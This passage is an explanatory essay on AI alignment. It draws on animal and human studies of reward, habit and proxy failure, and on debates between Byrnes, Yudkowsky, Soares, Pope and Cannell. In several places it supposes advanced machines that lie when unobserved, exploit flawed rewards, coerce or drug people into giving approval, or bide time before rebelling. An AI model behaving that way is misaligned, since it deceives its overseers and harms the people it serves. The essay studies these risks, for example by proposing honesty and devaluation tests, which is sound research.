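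Byrnes later decided that he had overestimated the effect of pausing learning. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he argues that pausing by itself leads to phobias and risk aversion, and that kindness requires a reward tied to the right thing, here the belief that the aliens are happy. A reward that depends on thoughts can also be tied to the wrong thing. Byrnes counts curiosity as one of these "non-behaviorist" rewards and thinks it makes a machine more dangerous.

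One reader replied that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing Omega's button, and attributed human decency mostly to punishment and people's need for one another. Another reader pointed out that for most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong. Byrnes mostly agreed with the first reader, and said that he cites human kindness to prove that it is possible, not to show how common it is. Proof that kindness is possible is enough for an engineer looking for something to copy, but it is much less useful for predicting what a machine will do, because that requires some idea of how often the mechanism works.

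### Does honesty need a chance of getting caught?

A machine might one day be so capable that no person could catch it lying. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes debates with himself whether a human-like desire for approval would still keep such a machine honest.

Byrnes's pessimist argues that people mostly follow norms to protect their standing. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. This deters him only because he might really get caught. A superintelligent machine could find lies nobody would ever detect, so nothing would hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it. On this view, wanting approval leads to cooperation only among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another.

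The optimist replies that people also care about approval they could never receive. Someone may want to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash into approving of them. The optimist also questions whether Byrnes is afraid of getting caught lying. Byrnes worries about being caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public if he is sure he is right. This looks more like pride in being honest and correct.

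The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional contact with reality, because people who are isolated or have unchecked power over others tend to start behaving badly or irrationally. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. He held great though not absolute power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that programmers could perhaps find whatever makes people need this contact and adjust it in a machine.

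The pessimist doubts that a brain-like AI would stay honest when nobody is watching. If it keeps learning right and wrong from feedback, it will also learn the feedback's mistakes. If it stops learning from feedback, its old reactions will lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes.

Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in the right setup, such as one that leads a machine to take pride in honesty for its own sake. He adds that fear of getting caught is no substitute, because a ruthless machine with that fear would wait for a safer plan. A more hopeful reader of the notes argues that a sufficiently risk-averse machine would almost always cooperate. But this assumes that cooperation is more likely to succeed than rebellion, which could be false if the machine had a large enough advantage in power.

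Byrnes's evidence about pride is mainly introspection, but Abeler's experiments partly support both sides. People lie less when someone could look up the truth, as the pessimist would expect. But even when nobody can, they pass up most of the money they could make by lying, which fear of exposure doesn't easily explain.

### Machines with and without a social reward

The die-roll and wallet results don't apply to an engineered learner with no social reward. Its c and k would both be zero, so once it had learned that lying increased its reward, it would very probably lie whenever the gain exceeded the expected penalty. It would score close to 1 on Abeler's scale. The fall in parking violations is the most relevant human evidence here, because it suggests that penalties should control such a learner well where operators can check its work, but have almost no effect elsewhere.

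If programmers copied human social rewards into a machine, the human studies would be a fair guide to its behavior as long as people could still judge it. The machine would probably forgo most of what it could gain by lying in private. It would also bend rules when it could describe its actions flatteringly, as Batson's students did, and grow bolder if there were no consequences. But the average of 0.234 could be misleading. If it comes from a mixture of honest people and liars, the copies of one system would all be honest or all be liars. The wide variation between countries suggests that training could matter as much as the reward function. A careless imitation that rewarded the machine for smiles on a camera would be behaviorist, and would give no protection against dishonesty when the camera was off.

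No study here covers a machine far more powerful than its judges. Even the diplomats still answered to their own governments. A machine that powerful could control what anyone suspected, so only its dislike of lying, and not its dislike of looking dishonest, would keep it honest. It would also face much larger temptations. In the earlier sum, a c of 2 outweighs a gain of 1 but would barely offset a gain of 1,000. The wallet study suggests that the discomfort of dishonesty can grow with the stakes, but it only tested amounts up to about $94. A machine that was honest mainly for the sake of approval would probably stop being honest once it no longer needed anyone's good opinion.

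Under ordinary supervision, a machine that dislikes lying and one that only fears exposure could behave identically. Developers could try to tell them apart with a version of the die-roll experiment. They would ask the machine to report many random events and vary whether it believes anyone can check its reports. They would have to do this early, because a more capable machine would be more likely to suspect a hidden check.

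## Animals that keep working for the wrong thing

Norwegian diplomats in New York had no unpaid parking tickets, even when nobody could make them pay. Apparently, people can keep behaving as one set of rewards and penalties taught them after they move somewhere with different ones. This is good when they have learned to be honest, but animals also persist in behavior that is no longer rewarded, and some go hungry because of it. These animals may show how goal drift happens within one lifetime, which is a separate question from whether the reward function still serves reproduction.

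### Coins that pigs wouldn't deposit

Keller and Marian Breland ran a business in Arkansas that used food rewards to train animals for zoos, fairs and television commercials. They had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species by the time they published *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), which described some cases where the training went wrong.

One pig learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each helping of food. At first it worked fast. Over several weeks it began to repeatedly drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough to eat. The Brelands saw this in pig after pig. They suspected that the animals weren't hungry enough, but making them hungrier made the problem worse.

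A raccoon that had to put coins in a metal box had similar trouble. When it had one coin, it rubbed the coin against the inside of the box and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. Once it had two coins, it rubbed them together for minutes at a time, and it did this more and more even though the rubbing earned it nothing. About 20% of the chickens that were supposed to peck toy capsules off a slide dragged some of the capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor.

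Pigs root for food, raccoons rub and wash crayfish, and chickens break open seed pods. The Brelands therefore concluded that "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior", and called this *instinctive drift*. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) observed that the animals had begun to respond to things that had once meant nothing to them as they would around food, before any food arrived. Once the coin had come to predict food, the pig treated it rather like food.

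These are trainers' stories, with no control groups and few counts. But the animals had done the task correctly at first, so they had learned it. The value they had learned to give the coin was also right, since coins did lead to food. The problem was how they behaved toward an object that predicted food.

### Pigeons that peck away their food

Pigeons do something similar under better controlled conditions. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes an experiment in which Brown and Jenkins turned on a light shortly before giving pigeons grain. The birds didn't have to do anything to get the grain, but 68 of 70 pecked the light within 160 trials, and most first did so between trials 20 and 40.

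Williams and Williams (1969) ran an experiment in which a pigeon's peck turned off a light and cancelled the food. According to Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, most of the birds pecked less than they would have otherwise but still lost a significant amount of food. The reduced pecking suggests that they noticed the penalty. Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, compared a red light, where a peck cancelled the food, with a white light, where pecking made no difference, and found that the penalty affected the birds' pecking but did not stop it.

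Lesaint and colleagues explain this with a model that has two parts. A planner learns that pecking cancels the food. A model-free system attaches value to objects and draws the bird toward the most valuable ones. Suppose the food is worth 1, and w is the weight that the bird gives to the model-free system. Then, in simplified form,

score(peck) = (1 − w) × (−1) + w × V(light)

and holding back scores 0. If food has always followed the light, V(light) is 1. A bird with a w of 0.8 gives pecking a score of −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, so it pecks. Its pecks cancel food, which lowers the light's value, and when that value reaches 0.25 the two options score the same. If the light's value matches how often food follows it, the bird will end up pecking on about three trials in four. It never quits, because the food returns whenever it holds back, and the light becomes attractive again. A bird with a w of 0.2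 gives pecking a score of −0.6 and leaves the light alone.

The planner in this model is never mistaken, but it has too little influence over what the bird does. The model may also explain why a later experiment by Sanabria and colleagues found much less harmful pecking, since those pigeons may have relied more on planning. But the two experiments used different procedures, and Lesaint and colleagues adjusted the model's settings by hand so that its behavior resembled the results. The model therefore shows only that a conflict between two systems could cause the pecking.

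### Rats that pursue the cue

Individual rats differ in this way too. *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (Flagel, Clark and colleagues, 2011) describes experiments in which a lever appeared for eight seconds, and then food arrived in a tray elsewhere in the cage, whatever the rat did. Some rats, called *sign-trackers*, ran to the lever and handled it. Others, called *goal-trackers*, went to the tray and waited.

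The researchers mostly used two lines of rats, bred for strong or weak reactions to an unfamiliar place. The strong reactors became sign-trackers and the weak reactors became goal-trackers. Both learned at about the same rate, so they seemed to know equally well that the lever predicted food. But when the rats could make the lever appear without food by poking their noses into a hole, the lever was a more effective reward for the sign-trackers.

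In sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew and the response to food shrank, much as in the monkeys that learned about a flash of light. In goal-trackers, the response to food stayed at full strength. Flagel and colleagues then gave other rats a drug that blocks dopamine during seven training sessions, and tested them without it in the eighth. The sign-trackers had not learned to approach the lever, while the goal-trackers went to the tray as readily as rats that had never had the drug.

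*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, considers this a problem for the theory that dopamine is purely a prediction error, because both kinds of rat had learned what the lever predicted. Dopamine seems to matter more for making a cue attractive than for learning what it predicts.

These rats lost nothing by handling the lever, since the food came anyway. A preference for cues would matter more if sign-trackers kept it when the food changed. Several studies suggest they do, according to *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking*, but a more recent study disputes this.

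### Food the rat no longer wants

Adams and Dickinson devised the *outcome devaluation* test to check whether a rat that presses a lever for food does so because it wants the food. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the test. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters either let it eat pellets until it is full or make it ill after it eats them. Finally, they return it to the lever and count its presses.

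No pellets arrive during this last stage, because the rat could otherwise learn by trial and error that pressing now brings something unpleasant. Without them, it has to combine two things it already knows: that the lever produces pellets and that it no longer wants pellets.

Once rats associate a food pellet with illness, they press the lever for it less if their training was moderate, but keep pressing if it was extensive. Researchers take the continued pressing as evidence of a habit. A planner would imagine the pellet, find that it is now worth, say, −1, and leave the lever alone. A habit learner would use a stored value for pressing, which might still be 1 because the rat was away from the lever when it became ill. That value would fall only as presses went unrewarded. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would take seven presses to fall below half.

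The overtrained rat has correctly stopped wanting the pellets, and only its behavior is out of date. This makes it a milder case than an animal whose goals have gone wrong.

### Why people don't behave like the rats

By 2018, only one experiment had shown that longer training produces this kind of habit in people. In that experiment, from 2009, Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for two kinds of snack, then let them eat one kind until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one day.

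De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such habits and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had six practice trials and others had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that this wrist would get no more shocks. If longer practice had created a habit, the students with 99 trials should have pressed the useless pedal more often, but they didn't. Two of the other attempts used Tricomi's task.

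Two more groups have since failed to reproduce Tricomi's result. In both experiments, most people kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after a single day of training. Both groups took this to mean that the task creates habits so quickly that more training makes no difference.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a more mundane explanation, that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it right away and might have been saving it for later. The researchers replaced snacks with money and made one response lose money instead of earning it. Most of the 107 students they analyzed then adjusted their behavior, whether they had trained for one day or three. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. A reanalysis of the two earlier experiments also found more apparent habits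 in people for whom the snack had lost less of its appeal.

In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a different test, in which responding began to prevent the reward, as it did for the pigeons. This test didn't detect habits either.

People form habits, but they can usually override them if they have time to think. Hardwick and colleagues found that people gave habitual responses when forced to react quickly, but chose correctly when they had longer to prepare. A few days of pressing keys may also be too little practice to form a habit as strong as one built by years of driving the same route to work.

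### Preferences fixed in childhood

Some goals do seem to become fixed. Kendrick and colleagues (1998), in *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, had ewes raise newborn goats and female goats raise newborn lambs. As adults, the animals preferred to socialize and mate with their foster mother's species. They then lived with only their own species for three years. The females' preferences reversed within a year or two, but the males' hardly changed.

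This is closer to a fixed goal than the overtrained rats' behavior is. A male sheep that courts goats adapts his behavior to the situation instead of repeating an old movement, and years among other sheep don't change what he wants. His learning rate for this kind of preference may fall almost to zero after infancy, or early experience may have changed the reward itself, so that courting goats stayed rewarding. The difference between the sexes suggests that evolution can adjust how long a preference stays open to change, and programmers could do the same.

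### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Unlike the male sheep, the salt-deprived rats in Robinson and Berridge's experiment changed what they pursued immediately, with no new experience of the reward.

The researchers fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid directly into the mouth. One lever appeared, with its own sound, before a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

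The researchers then gave the animals injections that made them crave salt for the first time, and the next day showed them the levers without any liquid.

| Lever | Before the injections | Short of salt, before tasting any |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | Turned away | Approached, sniffed and nibbled |
| Sugar | Approached and nibbled | No clear change |
| Neither | Almost no approaches | No clear change |

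The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. When the researchers later gave them the salty water, the rats licked their lips as if they liked it. Once their salt levels returned to normal, the lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted such strong salt again in the meantime.

The temporal-difference rule can't produce this. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. When the lever appears and no salt follows, the error is 0 − (−2) = 2, which raises the value toward zero but never above it, however many times this happens.

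Robinson and Berridge instead use an equation from an earlier model, which *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* sets out. If nothing of value follows the cue, it reduces to

wanting = r + log κ

where r is what the animal has learned about the cue and κ represents its current state. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1, log κ is 0, and the lever is still worth −2. If the shortage of salt raises κ to 20, the lever is worth −2 + 3 = 1.

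As it stands, the equation would make every lever more attractive, but only the salt lever changed. The brain must have remembered that this lever meant a salty taste and combined that memory with the body's need for salt. This is a kind of planning because it uses a prediction about the world, but it doesn't depend on remembering that salt was ever good.

Other experiments suggest a limit. Rats that had to choose an action to get salt sometimes didn't choose it when they became short of salt, until they had tasted salt while short of it. But in at least one experiment, rats short of salt immediately pressed more on a lever that had delivered it. Robinson and Berridge think the crucial factor is a distinctive cue that can become attractive by itself.

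### Reward that depends on the body's needs

The simplest explanation is that the reward value of salt is not fixed. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that tasting salt normally lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level. In rats short of salt, tasting it raised the neurons' activity even more than sugar had.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models this by making reward depend on how far the body is from balance. Suppose a rat is 3 units short of salt and a mouthful supplies 1. The shortage falls to 2, so the reward is 1. If the rat is already in balance, the same mouthful leaves it 1 unit over, and the reward is −1. The same reward function gives both results because it takes the state of the body as an input.

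Steven Byrnes thinks AI developers could use this arrangement. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he proposes an AI with learned predictors, like the brain's Thought Assessors, and a simple formula that sets how much each prediction matters. Operators could read this formula and edit it to change the AI's goals immediately, instead of waiting for the AI to learn from new rewards.

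This would avoid the slow recovery of Parkinson's patients who stopped their medication. But it would work only as long as each predictor kept tracking the right thing. A rat's body can measure salt directly, but nobody knows how to build a comparable sensor for something like human welfare.

### Byrnes's dilemma

If a machine's goals can go wrong either by changing or by staying the same, its builders have to decide when to let them change. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that letting them change and keeping them fixed are both dangerous.

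Builders who want a machine to care about human flourishing might reward it when people give it good feedback. If the machine's goals keep updating, it will learn to exploit the flaws in that reward. Byrnes gives the extreme example of a machine that kidnaps people's families to force them to give good feedback. The builders could try to prevent this by switching off the updates once the machine's goals looked right.

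But the machine would still have to learn facts to be useful, and new facts can change what a goal means. Byrnes describes a concept like flourishing as a loose bundle of associations, such as health, cheerfulness and freedom. If the machine invented a treatment that made people permanently healthy and cheerful but indifferent to everything they used to care about, the treatment would fit some of these associations and conflict with others. A person would imagine the result and notice how they felt about it, but a machine without human social instincts would have no such reaction to consult. Byrnes suggests that it might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or develop new concepts that it didn't care about.

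He thinks people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" partly means "good". When they ask whether something counts as flourishing, they use all of their moral judgment without noticing.

One reader objected that language models can already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral questions, and that people learn much of their morality from culture. Byrnes had argued in a note to the post that such questions are more familiar than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. The reader is probably right that a machine could learn to predict human judgments in many new cases, but it could do so without wanting to follow them.

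Stopping the updates also makes the machine's final goals depend on what it happened to learn first, as the male sheep's preferences depended on who raised them. It can preserve mistakes too, much as someone with a phobia may see thousands of harmless spiders and stay afraid. Byrnes attributes this to a fear that keeps confirming itself.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes both options as intuitively unacceptable, but mostly favors continued updating if one must be chosen. People already live that way, and a machine with foresight could protect the values it considered important. This is reassuring only if the machine has good values by the time it can protect them.

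Animals provide evidence about only part of this dilemma. Rats with electrodes and people who take drugs show what can happen when values keep following a faulty reward, and the male sheep show that a preference can stay fixed for years. None of the animals tests the claim that a goal loses its meaning as understanding grows, because a rat's idea of a food pellet doesn't change much. That claim depends on reasoning about machines.

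### Planners and habit learners

An engineered learner that plans would probably abandon a pointless task quickly, provided it wanted what the task used to earn. If it learned that its coins no longer bought anything, it could work out that collecting more was useless without having to try, as moderately trained rats and most people seem able to do. But if it had come to value the coins themselves, planning would make it better at collecting them and might not correct the goal.

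A planner like MuZero could also be slow to adjust when a reward changes. It relies on learned predictions of reward, so it would resemble the rats that had to taste salt again before they would work for it. It would need something like Byrnes's editable formula to react like the rats in the salt experiment.

A machine that ran on habit would keep doing the old task until enough unrewarded attempts had lowered the value it had learned for that task. A program that acts thousands of times a second might stop within moments. If its builders had switched off learning, it could continue indefinitely.

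Most capable machines would probably combine planning and habit, since MuZero's trained policy plays Atari well with almost no search. Outdated behavior should then be most common in quick, routine decisions, and might return if operators reduced the machine's thinking time to save money. Developers could look for it with a devaluation test. They would tell the machine that a familiar task had become worthless, withhold all reward so it couldn't learn from the results, and compare the choices it made after short and long thinking times.

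The pigs' problem is less likely to appear in a machine, because it would not have inherited food-getting movements that a coin could trigger. But a builder might create a similar problem by accident. For example, if the machine received a small bonus for each intermediate step, it might repeat those steps instead of finishing the job.

Over a long deployment, a machine is more likely to learn to exploit its reward than to keep pursuing an old goal. Byrnes notes that a machine must update its desires to learn habits, though not to plan. Habits save computation, so builders would have a commercial reason to leave the updates on. Byrnes suggests keeping any desires learned this way too weak to outweigh the ones that matter for safety, but nobody has yet shown how to do that in a brain-like AI.

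## Contraception, sweeteners and what evolution selected for

Someone who drinks diet soda gets the sweetness they wanted, so nothing has gone wrong with their learning. But a taste for sweetness presumably spread among our ancestors because sweet foods such as ripe fruit contained calories, and diet soda has almost none. The soda drinker's preference doesn't do what it evolved to do, even though it is an ordinary preference, unlike that of the male sheep whose unusual upbringing led them to court goats.

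### Where goals and reproduction come apart

Natural selection shaped people's goals indirectly. Genes became more common when the people who carried them left more surviving descendants. Some of those genes built a reward function, which then trained each person's learned values over a lifetime.

Goals can therefore diverge from reproduction at two points. *Evolutionary mismatch* occurs when the reward function encourages things that don't serve reproduction, which is what evolution selected it for. Goal drift happens later, when a person's learned goals diverge from the reward.

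| Case | What the reward function favors | What the person pursues | Where the gap lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet soda | Sweetness | Sweetness | Between reproduction and reward |
| Sex with contraception | Sex | Sex | Between reproduction and reward |
| Adopting an unrelated baby | Caring for a baby | Caring for a baby | Between reproduction and reward |
| Lifelong celibacy | Sex | A religious vow | Between reward and learned goals |
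| A hunger strike | Food | A political cause | Between reward and learned goals |

Adoption, like diet soda, probably satisfies an evolved drive without the result that the drive was selected for. In small ancestral groups, a helpless baby was usually a relative, so a reward for looking after it would have worked well enough without checking whether the baby was related.

Celibacy is harder to classify. A monk's vow may bring him the approval of people he admires, and if approval is an innate reward, as Byrnes proposes, he may still be following his reward function. The psychiatrist George Ainslie offers another explanation in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024). He suggests that a belief, such as the belief that avoiding a certain food is morally good, can become a goal in its own right if it makes a good enough story.

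Engineers would need different remedies for the two gaps. A better reward function would fix a mismatch, but it might do little to change a goal that no longer responds to reward.

### Supernormal stimuli

Other animals have mismatches too. Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on a parent's bill to get food, but the biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands. Oystercatchers tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. Biologists call such exaggerated triggers *supernormal stimuli*.

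In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The brown, dimpled glass apparently resembled a very large female. Ants were biting one of the males while he tried to mate with a bottle.

These are mostly innate responses rather than learned wants, so they are only indirect evidence about reward. They show that a simple built-in rule can work for a long time and then fail when something new fits the rule better than what it evolved to detect. Nobody designed the bottles to attract beetles, but people deliberately design products to appeal to other people. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, argues that the brain's valuation system evolved where resources were limited, and that modern marketing exploits it with goods that offer almost unlimited stimulation.

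Selection had to work through simple rules because a brain can't measure reproduction in time to learn from it. A person chooses lunch today, but any effect on their number of grandchildren appears decades later. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* describes the same problem in human institutions. Journal editors want to accept studies that will replicate, but they have to decide using the information available at the time.

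Yohan John and colleagues call the general pattern *proxy failure* in a 2023 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. A system that can't observe its goal rewards a measurable stand-in, and the pressure to score well then tends to make the stand-in a worse guide to the goal. They apply the idea to exam scores, peacocks' tails and the brain's dopamine signal.

In his commentary on the article, Ainslie objects to treating evolutionary fitness as the brain's goal. He argues that natural selection is too slow to keep reward up to date, so only reward can shape goals within a lifetime, and its connection with fitness is purely historical. Addictions depend on the same machinery as other rewarded goals, but he says they differ because the addict's preference is temporary. A smoker who lights up tonight will regret it tomorrow, whereas a couple who use contraception usually continue to endorse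 the choice.

Ainslie's test is a sensible way to tell addiction from contraception, but it would be little help with an engineered learner. A machine with a standard discount factor doesn't reverse its preferences as a reward gets closer, so it could exploit a flaw in its reward without regretting it, and the exploit would count as an ordinary goal under the test.

### Falling birth rates

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population constant. Nearly a fifth, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, are below 1.4, according to the news site Scoop.

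The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argued in August 2026 that world fertility had probably fallen below replacement. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that they put the world's replacement level at about 2.2 because some countries have higher child mortality or a different ratio of boys to girls at birth. The UN projects a fertility rate of 2.23 for 2026, just above that level. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that the two economists expect the world's population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN does.

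Modern contraception explains less of the fall in birth rates than the argument from evolution might suggest. French birth rates began falling in the eighteenth century, and much of Europe had small families before the pill, because couples married late, abstained or used withdrawal. Grant Miller and Kimberly Babiarz (2016) reviewed studies of family planning programs in poorer countries and found that, where the programs had a significant effect, they explained between 4% and 20% of the fall in fertility.

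The number of children people want seems to matter more. Lant Pritchett (1994) found that differences in the number of children women said they wanted accounted for about 90% of the differences in fertility between countries. That figure may be too high, since a mother of five may be reluctant to say she wanted three. Education and the cost of raising children both affect how many children people want. Researchers have no agreed way to separate the two effects, partly because a woman with more schooling gives up more income when she stops work. Melissa Kearney and colleagues (2022) couldn't trace the fall in US birth rates since 2007 to any particular change in costs or policy, and suspected that young adults' priorities had shifted.

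Fertility decline therefore has more than one cause. The reward function favors sex whether or not it leads to conception, which is a mismatch with what evolution selected for, and contraception makes it easy to have one without the other. But a person who postpones children to finish a degree is also acting on goals acquired from school, work and friends. We can't tell from birth rates whether their reward function favors those goals or whether the goals, though first learned through reward, have since diverged from what it favors.

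### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use sweeteners and contraception to argue that nobody can reliably choose an advanced AI's goals. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) imagines two aliens trying to predict what humans will want. According to *IABIED Book Review*, one alien expects people to care only about reproduction, because evolution selects for it. The other correctly expects people to have drives that used to go along with reproduction, such as a liking for tasty food, and to keep following them even after they understand evolution.

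AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) draws a parallel with machines. Developers can't directly install a desire to help people, so they train on something they can observe, such as whether people approve of the machine's answers. The machine acquires some preference that produces approved answers in training. When it later has far more control over its surroundings, it may find better ways to satisfy that preference, such as drugging people so that they express happiness. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them grew large once they had the technology to make Oreos and Doritos.

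The argument about new options is persuasive. A hunter-gatherer who loved sweetness could do little about it except look for fruit and honey. That love became a problem once people could manufacture whatever they liked, and a capable machine could also manufacture things.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a trained mind's preferences are nearly impossible to predict, but the human evidence for this is weaker. Sucralose would have surprised an alien who knew only that evolution selects for reproduction, but much less if the alien had also known that people's tongues respond to certain molecules and that their brains reward the response. Engineers would be in the better-informed alien's position because they would have written the reward function, though they would still have to find the loophole before the machine did.

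People who make this argument also tend to merge the two gaps. *IABIED Book Review* compares evolution's criterion with the objective programmers specify, and human desires with the goal a program learns. Its example is a program trained in 2022 to play the video game CoinRun. The program was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the program usually ran to the end anyway. It had learned the wrong goal from a correct reward function, whereas with sucralose the learning works and the reward function is at fault.

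An engineered learner that kept learning would probably correct the CoinRun mistake by itself, because running to the end of the level would stop bringing reward. Continued learning would not correct a sucralose mistake, and would instead make the learner better at finding sweeteners.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* objects to the argument's first step, that evolution optimized people for fitness. Strictly speaking, it didn't, because fitness only measures how strongly selection favors a trait. That is correct as biology, but engineers still face the problem, because they do have a purpose in mind and can fail to capture it in a reward function.

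### Different upbringings and different designers

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the common description of humans as trained by evolution on the savanna and then released into the modern world. Pope argues that people learn throughout their lives, so someone who grows up with supermarkets has had different training from someone who grew up hunting. They are separate training runs of similar learners, so we should expect them to behave differently.

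Pope also stresses how little evolution supervised learning within a lifetime. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation before selection slightly adjusts the genes. To repeat this, developers would have to build a learner whose training objective ignored human values, put vastly more optimization into its learning than into its design, and leave it unsupervised while it learned. Pope compares this to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps, and concludes that other carmakers can learn nothing from the resulting explosions.

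His point about separate training runs is right for most people who drink diet soda, but not for everyone. Contraceptive pills went on sale in 1960, and within a few years millions of women who had grown up without them were taking them. The pill served goals these women already had, and they could work out what it would do for them. A machine that plans could adopt a new invention just as quickly.

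The landmines are also less far-fetched than Pope suggests. Byrnes expects builders to start with whatever reward function is easy to write, without the human social instincts. The learner might also learn a great deal between corrections. If a machine makes 100 updates a second and its developers revise the reward function once a week, it makes about 60 million updates between revisions. If 1,000 copies pool their experience, the total is 60 billion, about 50 times the number Pope assumes for a person in a generation.

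*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* questions a different step, the inference that something is irrelevant to other cases once we understand why it happened. That reasoning would rule out most comparisons. The objection seems fair, since the comparison should hold to the extent that the two cases share a mechanism, and both have a reward function that stands in for something its designer can't measure.

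Byrnes rejects the comparison and offers another. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he proposes that the genome corresponds to a program's source code, a human lifetime to the training run, an adult to the trained program, and evolution to the engineers. He doubts that engineers would set up an automatic search for a whole learning algorithm, because such searches work best for things that are complicated but take little computation to run, such as a program that labels pictures. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles, but a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

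If Byrnes is right, addiction and flattery are better evidence than sucralose about how a machine learns, because they happen within a lifetime. Engineers would write the reward function by trial and error, so what they reward could still differ from what they intend, just as what humans find rewarding can differ from what helps them reproduce. Byrnes says he has no idea whether a machine built this way would be easier or harder to make safe than an evolved one.

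### Eight billion people

In his 2023 essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell disputes that anything went wrong. He points out that humans outnumber a typical species of great ape by more than 10,000 to one. If intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, he argues, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilizations that died out this way, but there are none. He accepts that we could only ask the question on a planet where things had gone fairly well.

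His critics reply that selection doesn't favor large populations. It favors genes that become more common relative to other genes, even when the whole species suffers. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5% more offspring than everyone else, but also fouls the surroundings for everybody. If a share p of the population carries it, let

offspring per non-carrier = 1 − 0.2p

offspring per carrier = 1.05 × (1 − 0.2p)

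Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until everyone has it (p = 1). Each individual then leaves only 0.84 offspring, so the population shrinks by 16% a generation.

The critics are right about how selection works, and people plainly don't try to maximize their share of the gene pool. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares tests this by asking readers whether they would agree to die if something made from their atoms would then spread their genes as effectively as possible. Hardly anyone would welcome that offer.

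But Cannell is also right that drives which only approximate reproduction produced an enormous number of people. A machine with an imperfect reward function might likewise do most of what its builders wanted for a long time. However, population size responds slowly to changes in fertility. World population will keep growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement, because so many people are still young. Much of the growth also came from fewer people dying young, so it is weak evidence of how well the old drives work now that people can separate sex from children.

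Selection may eventually counter the effect of contraception on birth rates. Suppose 1% of people belong to a group that averages four children per woman, everyone else averages 1.8, and children stay in the group they are born into. The group would become a majority after six generations, or about 170 years. One commenter on Cannell's essay expects something like this. Another doubts it, because culture changes much faster than genes and few communities can keep outside culture out.

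### Genes that make drinking unpleasant

Ainslie suggests that evolution is already correcting one flaw in the reward function, through a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations. One enzyme in the body turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and a second, ALDH2, breaks the acetaldehyde down. Many people in East Asia have a gene variant that produces a barely working form of ALDH2, so drinking makes them feel ill, as it does people taking disulfiram, a drug that blocks the same enzyme. A variant of another gene, ADH1B, speeds up the production of acetaldehyde.

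The ALDH2 variant makes drinking uncomfortable. People with two copies almost never become alcoholics, and one copy protects less. About 40% of Japanese people have at least one copy. Susumu Higuchi and colleagues (1994) tested 1,300 Japanese alcoholics for the variant and found that the share with one copy rose from 2.5% in 1979 to 13% in 1992. The population's genes can't have changed much in 13 years, so social pressure to drink had probably grown strong enough to overcome the discomfort.

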